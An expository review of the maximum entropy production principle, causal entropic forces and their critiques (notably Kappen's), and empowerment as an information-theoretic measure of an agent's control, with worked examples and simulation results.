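A laboratory test has an advantage over both climates and chemical models if the experimenter can calculate the maximum beforehand and then measure how close the system comes to it. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, built such a test from an electric circuit. They suspended silver flakes in alcohol in a glass vial and applied a voltage between two steel needles 6 millimetres apart. The electric field polarises the flakes, which can then link into a chain that conducts current between the needles. A large resistor in series with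 the vial limited the current.

The source voltage was fixed, so the entropy production of the whole circuit was proportional to the current. The current would reach its upper limit if the vial had no resistance. In 21 runs where a single vial formed a chain, the final current averaged 96.6 per cent of this limit.

The main experiment connected two nominally identical vials in parallel. In 14 of the 15 runs that Han and colleagues list, only one vial ended up with a conducting chain, and the current through the other was negligible. The total current averaged 97.6 per cent of the limit. In the remaining run, at 300 volts (the highest they used), both vials formed chains and carried 54 and 44 per cent of the limit. Occasionally a chain broke and the current switched to the other vial.

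Han and colleagues interpret this as the selection of the path that produces entropy fastest, but the mechanism they describe seems to explain it without any general law. Before a chain formed, both vials had nearly the full 80 volts across them. In one 80-volt run the final current was 97.7 per cent of the limit, so by Ohm's law almost all the voltage was then across the resistor, leaving about 2 volts across the vials. The flakes needed at least 40 volts to assemble, so once a chain formed in one vial, the voltage was too low for a chain to form in the other.

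The closeness to the maximum is also less striking than it looks. With a resistor of 500,000 ohms, a chain of about 12,000 ohms is enough to reach 97.7 per cent of the maximum, and a piece of copper wire would get closer. The figure is high because the silver chain's resistance is small compared with the resistor's, and it would have been lower with a smaller resistor.

It also matters whether one measures entropy production in a single vial or in the whole circuit. The heat released inside a vial peaks at a quarter of the circuit's limit, when the vial's resistance equals the resistor's. As the chain conducts better beyond that point, the vial's share falls, to about 2 per cent in the 80-volt example, while the total keeps rising. Han and colleagues accept that any version of MEP must specify which of these it means. They also distinguish a principle about final states from one about paths,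 and note that the final-state version would seem to favour a chain in *both* vials, because two chains should carry more current than one. They count the result as support for the path version. But the vials were nominally identical and chance decided which chain formed first, so no measurement made beforehand identified the winner as the more efficient path.

An experiment could distinguish the effect of electrical attraction from a law of maximum entropy production by supplying a fixed current instead of a fixed voltage. Heat production would then be proportional to resistance, so a conducting chain would reduce both. The flakes would still attract each other electrically, so chains would probably form anyway, and entropy production would fall as they did. If that happened, the higher dissipation in the original circuit would be a result of the fixed-voltage setup.

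### Inference or law

Dewar (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, tentatively suggests that MEP is Jaynes's rule applied to systems out of equilibrium, rather than a physical principle. On this reading, a wrong prediction counts against the modeller's assumptions and not against MEP. If the prediction for Mercury is wrong, for instance, the reason is that the modeller didn't account for the planet's lack of air.

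This reading makes sense of the uneven record, because MEP should do well where the modeller has included everything that matters and badly where something is missing. Dyke and Kleidon explain its successes in this way. Failures are also useful on this reading, because they may reveal physics that nobody had included. *Maximum Caliber Inference and the Stochastic Ising Model* (2016) argues that, for this reason, a failure of maximum-entropy inference in general can be more useful than a success.

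On the inference reading, a successful prediction is only weak support for MEP, because a failed one wouldn't count against it. If Paltridge's model fits the Earth, that means energy balance and a few other facts were enough to predict the heat transport. It doesn't mean that the atmosphere samples different flows and settles into the most dissipative one, or that anything pushes it toward the maximum. Dewar also concedes that nobody has rigorously shown MEP to be equivalent to Jaynes's rule far from equilibrium, so even its standing as a sound method of inference isn't yet established there.

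The parent method, maximum-entropy inference, may also be unreliable out of equilibrium. In *About the maximum entropy principle in non equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Auletta, Rondoni and Vulpiani (2015) present several non-equilibrium cases where it gives incorrect predictions. They attribute its success at equilibrium to fortunate features of equilibrium physics, and argue that elsewhere a detailed analysis of the dynamics is unavoidable. A follower of Jaynes would answer that the constraints were wrong in each case. That may be so, but the method saves no work if the only way to find the right constraints is to work out the dynamics first.

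Martyushev and Seleznev reject the inference reading. They regard MEP as a physical principle that experiments could refute. To test it, they propose measuring the entropy production of each state available to a complex system at a point where it can enter more than one. If the most probable state produces the least entropy, their generalised principle is false. They concede that Ziegler's principle is only a "working hypothesis" beyond linear systems.

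If MEP is a law, it could explain why fluids convect or crystals branch, and it would apply to systems whose equations nobody can solve. One philosophical argument for this reading is that if a rule regularly identifies the state a system adopts, it must reflect something about nature and can't be only a way of coping with ignorance. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a record of regular success, which the climate results and the Schlögl model don't supply.

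Anyone who reads the principle as a law also has to account for its failures. Restricting its domain is legitimate, as it is for Ohm's law, but only if one draws the boundary before seeing the result. Han and colleagues recognise the danger in their own field. Someone can always call a system's rate of entropy production the maximum that the constraints allow, whatever that rate is, and then the principle predicts nothing.

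Some critics say there is no place for an additional principle where the equations of motion already determine what happens. Martyushev and Seleznev reply that this would also rule out the principle of least action, which physicists value although it is equivalent to Newton's equations. The comparison is fair, but least action adds no force to those already acting on a ball. If MEP turned out to be a law of the same sort, it would be a convenient way to describe the dynamics, and systems would tend toward high dissipation only to the extent that the dynamics made them do so.

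Advocates cannot treat MEP as a method of inference, which tests cannot refute, and also claim that it governs how physical systems behave. Wissner-Gross and Freer start from the premise that physical systems are biased toward rapid entropy production. This premise describes how systems behave, so it needs MEP to be a physical law. Tests can refute such a law, and so far they have not established it.

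### The principle in 2026

Outside the near-equilibrium cases that Ziegler's principle covers, MEP is a heuristic that has given good answers in some models and absurd ones in others, and its users disagree about whether an absurd answer counts against it. Han and colleagues, who support the principle and extend it to the growth of technological civilisations, wrote in November 2026 that it is "still a heavily debated field of research, and not generally accepted". They attribute this to a shortage of precise, reproducible experiments. More measurements would help, especially from systems where the known mechanism and the proposed law predict different results.

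## Causal entropic forces

Although Wissner-Gross and Freer open with maximum entropy production (MEP), they model their formula on an older kind of force that nobody disputes. An entropic force is a pull toward conditions that many microscopic arrangements can produce. Rubber contracts because of one. Picture a rubber molecule as a chain of six links, each 1 nanometre long and pointing either left or right. Only one arrangement puts the far end 6 nanometres to the right of the near end, but 6 arrangements put it at 4 nanometres, 15 put it at 2, and 20 bring the two ends together. Random knocks from neighbouring molecules keep flipping the links, so a stretched chain soon crumples unless something holds it. The strength of the pull is

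F = T∇S,

where T is the temperature, S is the entropy of each end-to-end distance, and ∇S is the slope of that entropy. At room temperature, the formula gives an average pull of about 4 piconewtons as the chain stretches from 4 nanometres to 6.

This pull is the combined effect of the knocks, which crumple the chain whether or not we describe them in terms of entropy. It requires no foresight, and neither do the other examples in *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025), such as hard spheres that form crystals without attracting one another.

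### From states to paths

In the ordinary formula, a microstate is an arrangement at one instant. Wissner-Gross and Freer replace it with a whole path x(t), which describes how all the positions and momenta change over a fixed duration τ. They then group together all the paths that begin at the same present state. Each present state X now has an entropy of its own, the causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

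The integral runs over every path that starts at x(0), and Pr is the probability of each path, averaged over everything the environment might do. Apart from the factor of Boltzmann's constant, k_B, the expression is the Shannon entropy of the system's future paths. The word "causal" means only that the paths are possible consequences of the present state.

The causal entropic force points in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

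F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀.

The causal entropic force has two free parameters. The horizon τ sets how far ahead the paths extend, and the "causal path temperature" T_c sets how strongly the system responds. T_c looks like the temperature T in the rubber formula, but it is not a measurable temperature, and whoever runs the simulation chooses its value.

According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same at every position, because no position then has more possible futures than another. They say it also vanishes as the time horizon shrinks to zero, and when the system and its environment are deterministic, because each state then has only one future.

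The simulations in "Causal Entropic Forces" assume that a heat bath gives the controlled parts of the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. The force can then be calculated from imagined futures, each of which begins with a kick in some direction. It is the average of these first kicks, weighted by the diversity of the paths they make reachable. The equations for the imagined futures include friction, random kicks and the system's internal forces, but not the causal entropic force. The system therefore moves toward states that would leave many futures open if the force were switched off. With the force on, its actual future may be quite narrow. For example, a particle held at the centre of a box by a strong force explores less of the box than one that drifts freely.

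### What maximum entropy production contributes

Before their first formula, Wissner-Gross and Freer write that the bias toward maximum entropy production (MEP) "is reflected by" a system's evolution toward states of higher entropy, which they describe with F = T∇S. This formula follows from ordinary statistical mechanics, and a stretched rubber band contracts whether or not MEP is true. An entropy gradient also doesn't imply that a system's entropy increases as fast as its constraints allow.

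Wissner-Gross and Freer next consider a system that maximises entropy production between now and time τ, instead of "greedily maximizing instantaneous entropy production". They don't derive this from MEP, but describe it as a natural generalisation "inspired by" work in cosmology, earth science and game-playing programs. They write that "we can also contemplate" entropic forces over paths, and then define the force.

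The maximum entropy production principle (MEP) may have suggested the formula for causal entropic forces, but it would not entail that formula even if it were proved and extended to a long horizon. The extended principle would favour states from which a system goes on to produce the most entropy, whereas a causal entropic force depends on the variety of paths open to the system. A pollen grain in still water produces no entropy wherever it floats, so the extended principle would not favour the middle of the glass, but a causal entropic force could draw the grain there.

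The science writer Philip Ball (2013) conflated path entropy with entropy production in an early account of the work, describing causal path entropy as "the entropy production for all possible paths the particle might take".

Wissner-Gross and Freer also make a more technical link to MEP by presenting S_c as a special form of the path entropy that Dewar used in his attempted proof of that principle. They point out that slopes of Dewar's more general quantity only describe a system's large-scale behaviour. Because S_c depends only on the present state, its slope is defined for each moving part, and they say it "can be treated as a real microscopic force". The slope is mathematically well defined, but so is the slope of any smooth function of position, and the existence of a slope does not show that a physical force acts on the system.

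### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is farthest from the walls and so leaves the most room for random motion. Ordinary diffusion does not produce this result. Without the force, they write, the average position of many drifting particles would move toward the centre, but the most likely position of a single particle would remain where it started.

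The second system was the cart that swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would pass through every angle too, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momentum. While balanced, the pole wobbled in a way that reminded them of the slight swaying of a standing person.

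The other two simulations copy tests of animal intelligence. One resembles experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use an object to get at something out of reach. The force acts only on a large disc, which is too big to fit into a tube that holds a small disc. A second small disc lies outside the tube. The large disc knocked the second small disc into the tube, which released the first, and then bumped the first around.

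The last test resembles experiments in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope at once. Two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a light handle attached to one end of a string. The string runs around a movable bar that supports a third disc, which neither of the others can reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling both handles together would move the bar far more than pulling one. They also started the two discs in unequal positions, so that bad timing would pull the string away from one of them. Each disc followed its own causal entropic force. The two discs lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought the third disc within reach.

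Wissner-Gross and Freer believe these were the first successes on such tests by "only a simple physical process". But they chose what counts toward the diversity of future paths, and this choice partly guides the behavior, as a task reward would. They measured diversity over every part of the system, so freeing a trapped disc increases it by adding that disc's possible movements. If they had counted only the large disc's position, emptying the tube would have increased diversity much less.

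Interesting behaviour appeared in all four systems only when two conditions were met. The energy k_BT_c had to exceed the typical energy of the system's own motion, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's typical timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. For a light 1-metre pole with a 1-kilogram weight at its end, that time is a little over a second. Lifting the weight from bottom to top takes about 20 joules, so T_c would have to exceed 10^24 kelvin. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not claim that T_c is the temperature of anything, and it is too high to be one.

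### What could supply the force

The present state and the dynamics fix the probabilities of future paths, and S_c depends only on those probabilities, so the formula doesn't require the future to influence the present. Even so, something has to respond to events that have not happened and mostly never will. Thermal collisions move a rubber molecule through one arrangement after another, most of them crumpled, but a particle in a box takes only one of its possible paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer offer an analogy in which T_c is the rate at which the paths in a "hypothetical dynamical ensemble" turn into one another, but they do not identify a physical process that would cause this.

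The force could more plausibly come from an agent that predicts. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could learn a model of its world, use it to sample possible futures, and estimate the force from the sample. They add that this ability could help an organism survive change, so natural selection might favour it. Ball mentions the same possibility in an early account, but notes that in the simulations "the researchers just imposed that property". In such an agent, the "force" is a rule for choosing actions, and muscles or motors supply the physical force.

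Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) take this approach in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, where they simulate 800 agents on a surface. Each agent has a "cognitive map", a set of random paths it might follow from its current position. When two agents' maps overlap, some of these paths collide, which produces a force between the agents. The agents scattered at random when their maps were small. With increasingly large maps, they formed short chains, then a labyrinth and finally a pattern of cells. The strength of the force plays the same role as T_c and represents the agent's "cognitive competence".

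### Kappen's objection

Hilbert Kappen (2013) raised a more basic problem in *Comment*. He argued that the formula gives a force of zero in systems like the simulated ones.

His argument divides time into short steps. At each step, the system moves by an amount that depends on its present state, plus a random kick from a bell curve. If the next step depends only on the present state, the path entropy is a sum:

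S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + ⟨s₁(x₁)⟩ + ⟨s₂(x₂)⟩ + … + ⟨s_{T−1}(x_{T−1})⟩.

Here s_t is the entropy of a single step, T is now the number of steps, and the angle brackets denote an average over where the system might be by then. When a system has only one variable, the entropy of a step is

s = ½ ln(2πeν),

where ν is the variance of the kick. Gravity, springs and other internal forces do not appear in this expression. They shift the centre of the bell curve but don't change its width. If the kicks are equally strong everywhere, every step has the same entropy wherever the system is, so the total is the same for every starting state. The slope is then zero, and so is the force.

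A particle's path can have the same entropy near a hilltop as near a valley floor, even though its position spreads out more near the hilltop. Suppose each step doubles the particle's distance from the top of the hill, or halves its distance from the bottom of the valley, and then adds a random Gaussian kick of variance 1. After two steps, the variance of its position is 5 on the hill and 1.25 in the valley, but the entropy of its two-step path is 2.84 nats in both places. The path is exactly as uncertain as the kicks, because anyone who knows the starting point can work out the path from the kicks and the kicks from the path.

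*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) reaches the same result in a different setting. When the strength of the random fluctuations does not depend on the state, that strength alone determines the entropy of paths, because the fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty once the starting state is known.

Kappen's result also covers systems in which noise reaches only some of the variables. This is the case in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, where the heat bath acts only on the controlled parts. The result therefore implies that the force vanishes in more than the three cases they list, including in their own examples. Kappen concludes that one "cannot understand the reported intelligent behavior" from the mechanism they describe.

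**Continuous time requires a reference.** One might hope to escape the result by letting the time steps shrink to nothing. The variance of each kick then shrinks too, so the entropy of a single step falls without limit while the number of steps grows, and the path entropy diverges. The usual remedy is to compare the system with a reference process that has the same noise but different internal forces. If f is the drift (the average motion that forces cause) in the real system and g is the drift in the reference, the relative entropy for one variable is

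K(x₀) = ½ ⟨∫ (f − g)²/ν dt⟩.

This quantity is finite and can depend on the starting state, so its slope could supply a force. But the force also depends on g, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

For the same particle on the same spring, changing the reference can make the force that reduces K disappear. The particle's drift is f = −kx, toward the spring's resting point at x = 0. If the reference is a free particle, then g = 0 and K is smallest for a particle that starts at the resting point, so the force pushes the particle there. If the reference is instead a particle on an identical spring with its resting point at x = 1, then f − g is −k everywhere, K is the same for every starting point, and the force is zero.

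### Walls and hidden variables

One of the two exceptions Kappen allows is a wall that absorbs whatever hits it. Some of the probability disappears at such a wall, so path entropy can depend on how close the system is to it. The reported behaviour would then come entirely from the walls.

A random walk on a row of five cells shows how much the treatment of walls matters. The walker takes two steps, each left or right with equal probability. Under one rule, a walker that tries to move into the wall at an end cell stays put. Under another, the only move allowed from an end cell is inward, so the walker always takes it.

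| Starting cell | Path entropy if a blocked walker stays put | Path entropy if the end cell allows only one move |
|---|---|---|
| End | 2 ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Next to the end | 2 ln 2 | 1.5 ln 2 |
| Centre | 2 ln 2 | 2 ln 2 |

If a blocked walker stays put, every cell offers two equally likely outcomes at each step. Every start therefore leads to four equally likely two-step paths, and there is no force anywhere. If the end cell instead allows only one move, a step from there has no entropy. A walker that starts at the end then has one uncertain step, which gives a path entropy of ln 2. A walker that starts next to the end has an uncertain first step and an even chance of an uncertain second step, which gives 1.5 ln 2. Path entropy now rises toward the centre because the noise differs between cells, so the force points inward.

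The wall affects path entropy only in cells from which a path could hit it within the horizon. With a two-step horizon in a row of 101 cells, the path entropy would be 2 ln 2 everywhere except in the two cells nearest each end.

The walker doesn't follow this slope on its own. From the cell next to the end, it still steps outward as often as inward, although the path entropy is ln 2 at the end and 2 ln 2 at the centre. In the long run, it spends a quarter of its time in each of the three inner cells and an eighth in each end cell, so it doesn't favour the centre over the cells beside it. A programmer would have to change the step probabilities to make it do so.

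It is unclear whether Wissner-Gross and Freer used elastic or absorbing walls. Kappen reports that collisions in all their examples are elastic, meaning that objects bounce off the walls without losing energy. A bouncing path is the mirror image of one that would have gone straight on, so it has the same entropy and produces no force. The main text of *Causal Entropic Forces* does not mention elastic collisions. It assigns zero probability to any path that leaves the allowed region. Elastic walls do this too, but they transfer the lost probability to the reflected path. The derivation of the force uses an ordinary bell curve for the first kick, with no reflected part, which fits absorbing walls better.

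In the five-cell example, suppose the walker can step off the row and any path that does so drops out of the sum. The path entropies are then ln 2, 1.5 ln 2 and 2 ln 2 from end to centre, the same as when the end cell allows only one move. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 raises the second value slightly, to ln 3. Absorbing walls could therefore explain why the particle moves to the centre of its box, but it is harder to see how they would lift a pole.

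The other exception occurs when some variables are hidden, meaning the calculation leaves them out. The next step then no longer depends only on the recorded present, so the simple sum fails. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle or the pole. But Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure path diversity over all parts of the system, which seems to rule out this explanation too.

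They do not appear to have published a reply to Kappen, so it remains unclear why the simulated objects moved as they did. An approximation may be the reason. The exact probability of a long path is hard to calculate, so Hornischer and colleagues estimated it from how widely the path spreads around its average position. But spread and path entropy can behave differently. In the version of the five-cell walk where a blocked walker stays put, the path entropy is the same from every starting cell. The average number of different cells the walker occupies, counting its starting cell, is 2 from an end cell, 2.25 from the next cell and 2.5 from the centre. A program that rewarded spread would therefore push the walker inward, even though the exact formula gives no force. If the original simulations relied on a similar shortcut, the motion they reported would be a real effect of a different objective.

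Researchers can also change the objective deliberately. For example, *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) describes a "kicked" variant that counts only the variability an agent controls.

A separate comment, Canessa's *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, disputes the originality of the formula. It compares Wissner-Gross and Freer's main equations with those of a model Canessa published in 2004, in which independent moving particles form an elastic body. The equations look alike, partly because the slope of any entropy, −Σ p ln p, has the same general form. But Canessa's probabilities belong to states of the body, not to future paths, and the 2004 equations contain no horizon. The algebra is therefore ordinary, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's contribution was to apply it to future paths.

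### Physics or a thought experiment

Early coverage disagreed about what kind of result this was. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) reported that Wissner-Gross and Freer had "proposed the existence of a force". A picture caption in Hewitt's *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (2013) attributed the balancing pole to "a modified version of thermodynamics". io9's interview with Wissner-Gross, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, called the idea a "Maximum Causal Entropy Production Principle". The name suggests a version of MEP, but io9 also called the idea a conjecture and described the force in the simulations as "an artificial pressure".

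The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. According to *Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013), one of their objections was that the physics is "made up", since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball replied that physicists, especially in cosmology and string theory, often ask what would happen if a system followed a different rule, and that the answers help them see which features of a theory matter. He considered this rule well motivated, partly because physicists had already invoked MEP for systems out of equilibrium, although only "in the moment, not in the future".

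Davis attributed the disagreement to a difference between fields. He told Ball that physicists may like a short equation that produces something resembling elementary intelligence, whereas he and Marcus judge a theory by how much it explains or computes and "care very little about parsimony".

Ball then partly conceded. He still thought the paper was sober, but he had since watched a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, and found it "rather over the top". The video compared the discs directly with cooperating animals and claimed that the software could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball asked whether the software had made any money or had only done well in a simple market simulation.

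The design of the simulations favours the thought-experiment reading, because a law of nature would not single out the object that represents the animal. Wissner-Gross and Freer write of "selectively applying" the force to chosen parts of a system. In the tool-use puzzle it acts on the large disc but not the two small ones, and in the balancing task it acts on the cart but not the pole.

Some later researchers have used causal path entropy without claiming that systems move in the direction that increases it. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses it to describe how many ways forward a system has, and illustrates this with a simple model of a poverty trap. It calls the claim that complex systems tend to follow causal entropic forces controversial, and avoids it. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the underlying principle as "an assertion about our knowledge"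 of a system's future path, which makes it a rule of inference like Jaynes's rather than a force.

Calling the work a thought experiment answers Marcus and Davis's objection, because a "what if" rule doesn't have to describe real particles, but it doesn't answer Kappen's. Even in a thought experiment, the behaviour has to follow from the rule. With uniform noise and elastic walls, the rule that Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote down produces no causal entropic force on the particle or the cart, and none on the discs unless hidden variables give rise to one.

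## Empowerment

Empowerment measures only the differences that an agent can make and then sense, whereas causal path entropy counts all of a system's possible futures, whether or not an agent could choose between them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment as a general measure of control in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They treat the route from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the agent's actions could send to its sensors. If the agent's choice of action makes no difference to what it senses afterwards, its empowerment is zero, however many actions it has.

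For an agent in state r, the definition is

E(r) = max I(A; S | r), where the maximum is over all action distributions p(a).

A is an action, or a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. The environment determines how likely each outcome is after each action, so only the probabilities of the actions can vary.

The maximisation matters because mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action. Suppose a left button always turns a lamp red, a right button always turns it green, and a middle button gives either colour at random. If an agent presses all three equally often, the mutual information between its choices and the lamp's colour is 0.67 bits. If it presses only the left and right buttons, equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit, the most that a two-coloured lamp can carry. Empowerment is this maximum, so it is 1 bit even if the agent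 usually presses the middle button.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this maximum by starting with equal probabilities for all actions and adjusting them repeatedly. At each step, it measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome and shifts probability toward the actions whose outcomes differ more. In the lamp example, the middle button's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9, and the estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80 and then 0.89.

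### Counting and climbing

In a discrete world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 cells in one move, 13 in two and 61 in five. If it senses its position, its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, but most end in the same cells as others and so don't increase empowerment.

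Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to be close, on average, to the rest of the maze. A ten-step calculation can therefore indicate how close a cell is to the rest of the maze, if the maze is fairly uniform.

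An agent can use empowerment to choose its actions one at a time. For each available action, it predicts the next state and calculates that state's empowerment, averaging over the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain. It then takes the action with the highest value. In a maze, the agent keeps moving until no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment. It may therefore stop at a local maximum, even when a cell with much higher empowerment is a few moves away, because reaching it would mean first passing through a cell with lower empowerment.

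The agent need not use the influence that empowerment measures. Salge and colleagues distinguish the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity, which only serve to score a state, from those that govern the agent's behaviour. An agent that has reached the best cell in the maze can stay there forever without visiting any of the other 45 reachable cells that made it the best.

Some options raise an agent's empowerment only as long as the agent doesn't take them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated an agent that could dig into a block of earth but could not climb. It usually stayed on the surface, where the places it could dig down to raised its empowerment. Digging would have trapped it in a hole with fewer places to go.

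In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the original measure potential empowerment and contrast it with effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour conveys to its future state. In their example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top, where many routes are open, while one that maximises effective empowerment runs down the different routes. They note that many algorithms for learning skills maximise effective empowerment, although it is called simply "empowerment" in some of the papers that introduce them.

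### Two rooms

Two hypothetical rooms each have four actions and four possible outcomes. In the controllable room, each action leads to its own outcome. In the random room, every action leads to any of the four outcomes with equal probability.

| | Controllable room | Random room |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of outcomes when the agent acts at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Uncertainty that remains once the action is known | 0 bits | 2 bits |
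| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An objective that rewards the entropy of outcomes under random action gives both rooms the same score. If the random room had eight equally likely outcomes, its entropy would be 3 bits, and an agent with that objective would prefer it to the room it could control. Empowerment in the random room would still be zero, because the agent's actions don't affect the outcome.

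Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of a television that shows white noise. An agent that values only the entropy of what it will see has reason to stay in front of the screen. The noise adds nothing to the agent's empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

### Weak controls and a sensitive future

Empowerment is harder to calculate in continuous worlds. It would be infinite if an agent could choose its actions and read its sensors with unlimited precision, so the calculation has to include noise and a limit on the actions. Even then, there is no general formula for the capacity.

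Tiomkin and colleagues found a practical way to compute empowerment for weak controls, which are actions too small to push the system wherever the agent likes. They first calculate the path the system would follow with no actions and no noise. Near that path, a small action shifts each later state by an amount proportional to the action. They calculate the constant of proportionality, or sensitivity, by multiplying the effects of the steps in between, some of which enlarge a small difference while others shrink it. The result is a linear Gaussian channel, in which the later state is the action times the sensitivity, plus noise that follows a bell curve.

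For one action and one sensor reading, the capacity of this channel is

C = ½ ln(1 + g²P/N),

where g is the sensitivity of the future state to the action, P is the variance of the actions (their "power") and N is the variance of the noise. If P/N = 1, empowerment is 0.35 nats at g = 1 and 2.31 nats at g = 10. With the same motor and the same noise, an agent can therefore gain empowerment only by moving to states where small actions have larger effects.

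The upright position of a pendulum is such a state. When a 1-metre pendulum is balanced upright, a slight tilt grows about 23-fold in a second, so a tiny push determines which way it falls. When the pendulum hangs down, gravity pulls it back, and the same push produces only a small swing.

In most systems, an action can shift the future in several directions. The method treats each direction as a separate channel and divides the available power among them to maximize their total capacity. Power goes first to the most sensitive direction and spreads to others as returns diminish.

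Tiomkin and colleagues also generalise the definition of empowerment so that a modeller can choose how long the agent acts, how long it then waits and which later states it observes. Several earlier quantities are special cases of this definition.

| Quantity | When the agent acts | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Original empowerment | Throughout the horizon | The final state |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponent | At the start | A state much later |
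| "Kicked" causal entropic force | At the start | The whole path that follows |

A Lyapunov exponent λ describes how quickly neighbouring paths separate. A small difference between them grows as exp(λt). The controlled version covers only the directions the agent can push in. With one such direction, the sensitivity g is exp(λt). If the only noise is a fixed error in the final reading, the capacity eventually grows by λ nats per unit of time. For λ = 1 and P/N = 1, the capacity is 3.00 nats after three units. This connects empowerment to the established mathematics of unstable systems without assuming anything about entropy production.

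The "kicked" force is closest to Wissner-Gross and Freer's proposal, but it can avoid the cancellation that Kappen identified. In the earlier example, a particle doubles its distance from a hilltop at each step, or halves its distance from a valley floor. With equal noise, its path entropy is the same in both places. If an agent gives the particle one push of variance 1, then reads its position before and after the next step with an error of variance 1, the readings can carry 0.90 nats about the push on the hill but only 0.41 in the valley. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer the hill.

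This difference depends on the imperfect readings. If the agent read every position exactly and the only noise came from random kicks to the particle, the first position would contain all the path's information about the push. The capacity would then be 0.35 nats in both places, and the force would again be zero. The observation noise in Tiomkin and colleagues' model therefore affects the force as well as keeping the numbers finite.

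### Pendulum tests

Tiomkin and colleagues tested their controller on a single pendulum, a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. It balanced all three upright without a task reward or a strategy tuned to each system's equations of motion, but to calculate the sensitivities it needed a model of how each system moves.

Salge and colleagues describe an earlier test that used a similar approximation to control a single pendulum. At each step, the controller compared five possible accelerations and chose the one that led to the highest expected empowerment. The pendulum swung up and came to rest upright, although on the way it passed through states with lower empowerment than those it had just left. A maze agent would have stopped at the first local peak in empowerment, but a moving pendulum can't keep both its speed and its position, so its motion carried it onward.

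The result depended on the settings. With other time steps and power limits, the pendulum swung back and forth indefinitely or stayed at the bottom. A stronger motor can reverse which of two states has more empowerment. Suppose one state has a single useful direction with g² = 9, and another has two directions with g² = 4 each, all with a noise variance of 1. At a power of 0.1, the first state has an empowerment of 0.32 nats and the second 0.18. At a power of 10, the first has 2.26 and the second 3.04, because there is now enough power to use both directions well. According to Salge and colleagues, the pendulum stays at the bottom because an agent with a strong motor can reach all the relevant positions from there, so it gains little by balancing.

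Pendulums suit empowerment maximization because the usual goal, the upright position, is also where small actions have the largest effect. Success with them is therefore weak evidence that the method works when the goal is a state with little empowerment, such as a charger at the end of a dead-end corridor.

### What the value depends on

Empowerment needs no task, but the result still depends on several of the modeller's choices, including the horizon. With a horizon of one move, a cell in the middle of a small room scores the same as a cell in an open field, because no wall is close enough to block a move. With a horizon long enough to reach every cell of a 10-by-10 maze from every other, each cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because the agent can do everything from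 anywhere.

An agent's empowerment can depend as much on its sensors as on its actions. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. When the agent could push the box and see it, values ranged from 5.93 bits far away to 7.79 bits nearby, because the agent could end in the same position with the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the value was 5.93 bits in every cell, although the agent affected the world in the same way. A fixed box lowered nearby values slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, whether or not the agent could see it.

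A designer can steer an agent through the choice of sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes an explicit sensor matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. This is useful, but it lets the designer's preferences enter through the sensor instead of through a reward.

The agent's body also affects its behavior. In the block world of Salge, Glackin and Polani, an agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and built staircases, while a flying agent with the same objective cleared blocks out of its way. The objective here counted only the places the agent could reach. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. It planned only one action at a time, but each step in building the bridge raised its fifteen-step empowerment.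 It also avoided the lava without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent's actions make no difference and its empowerment is zero.

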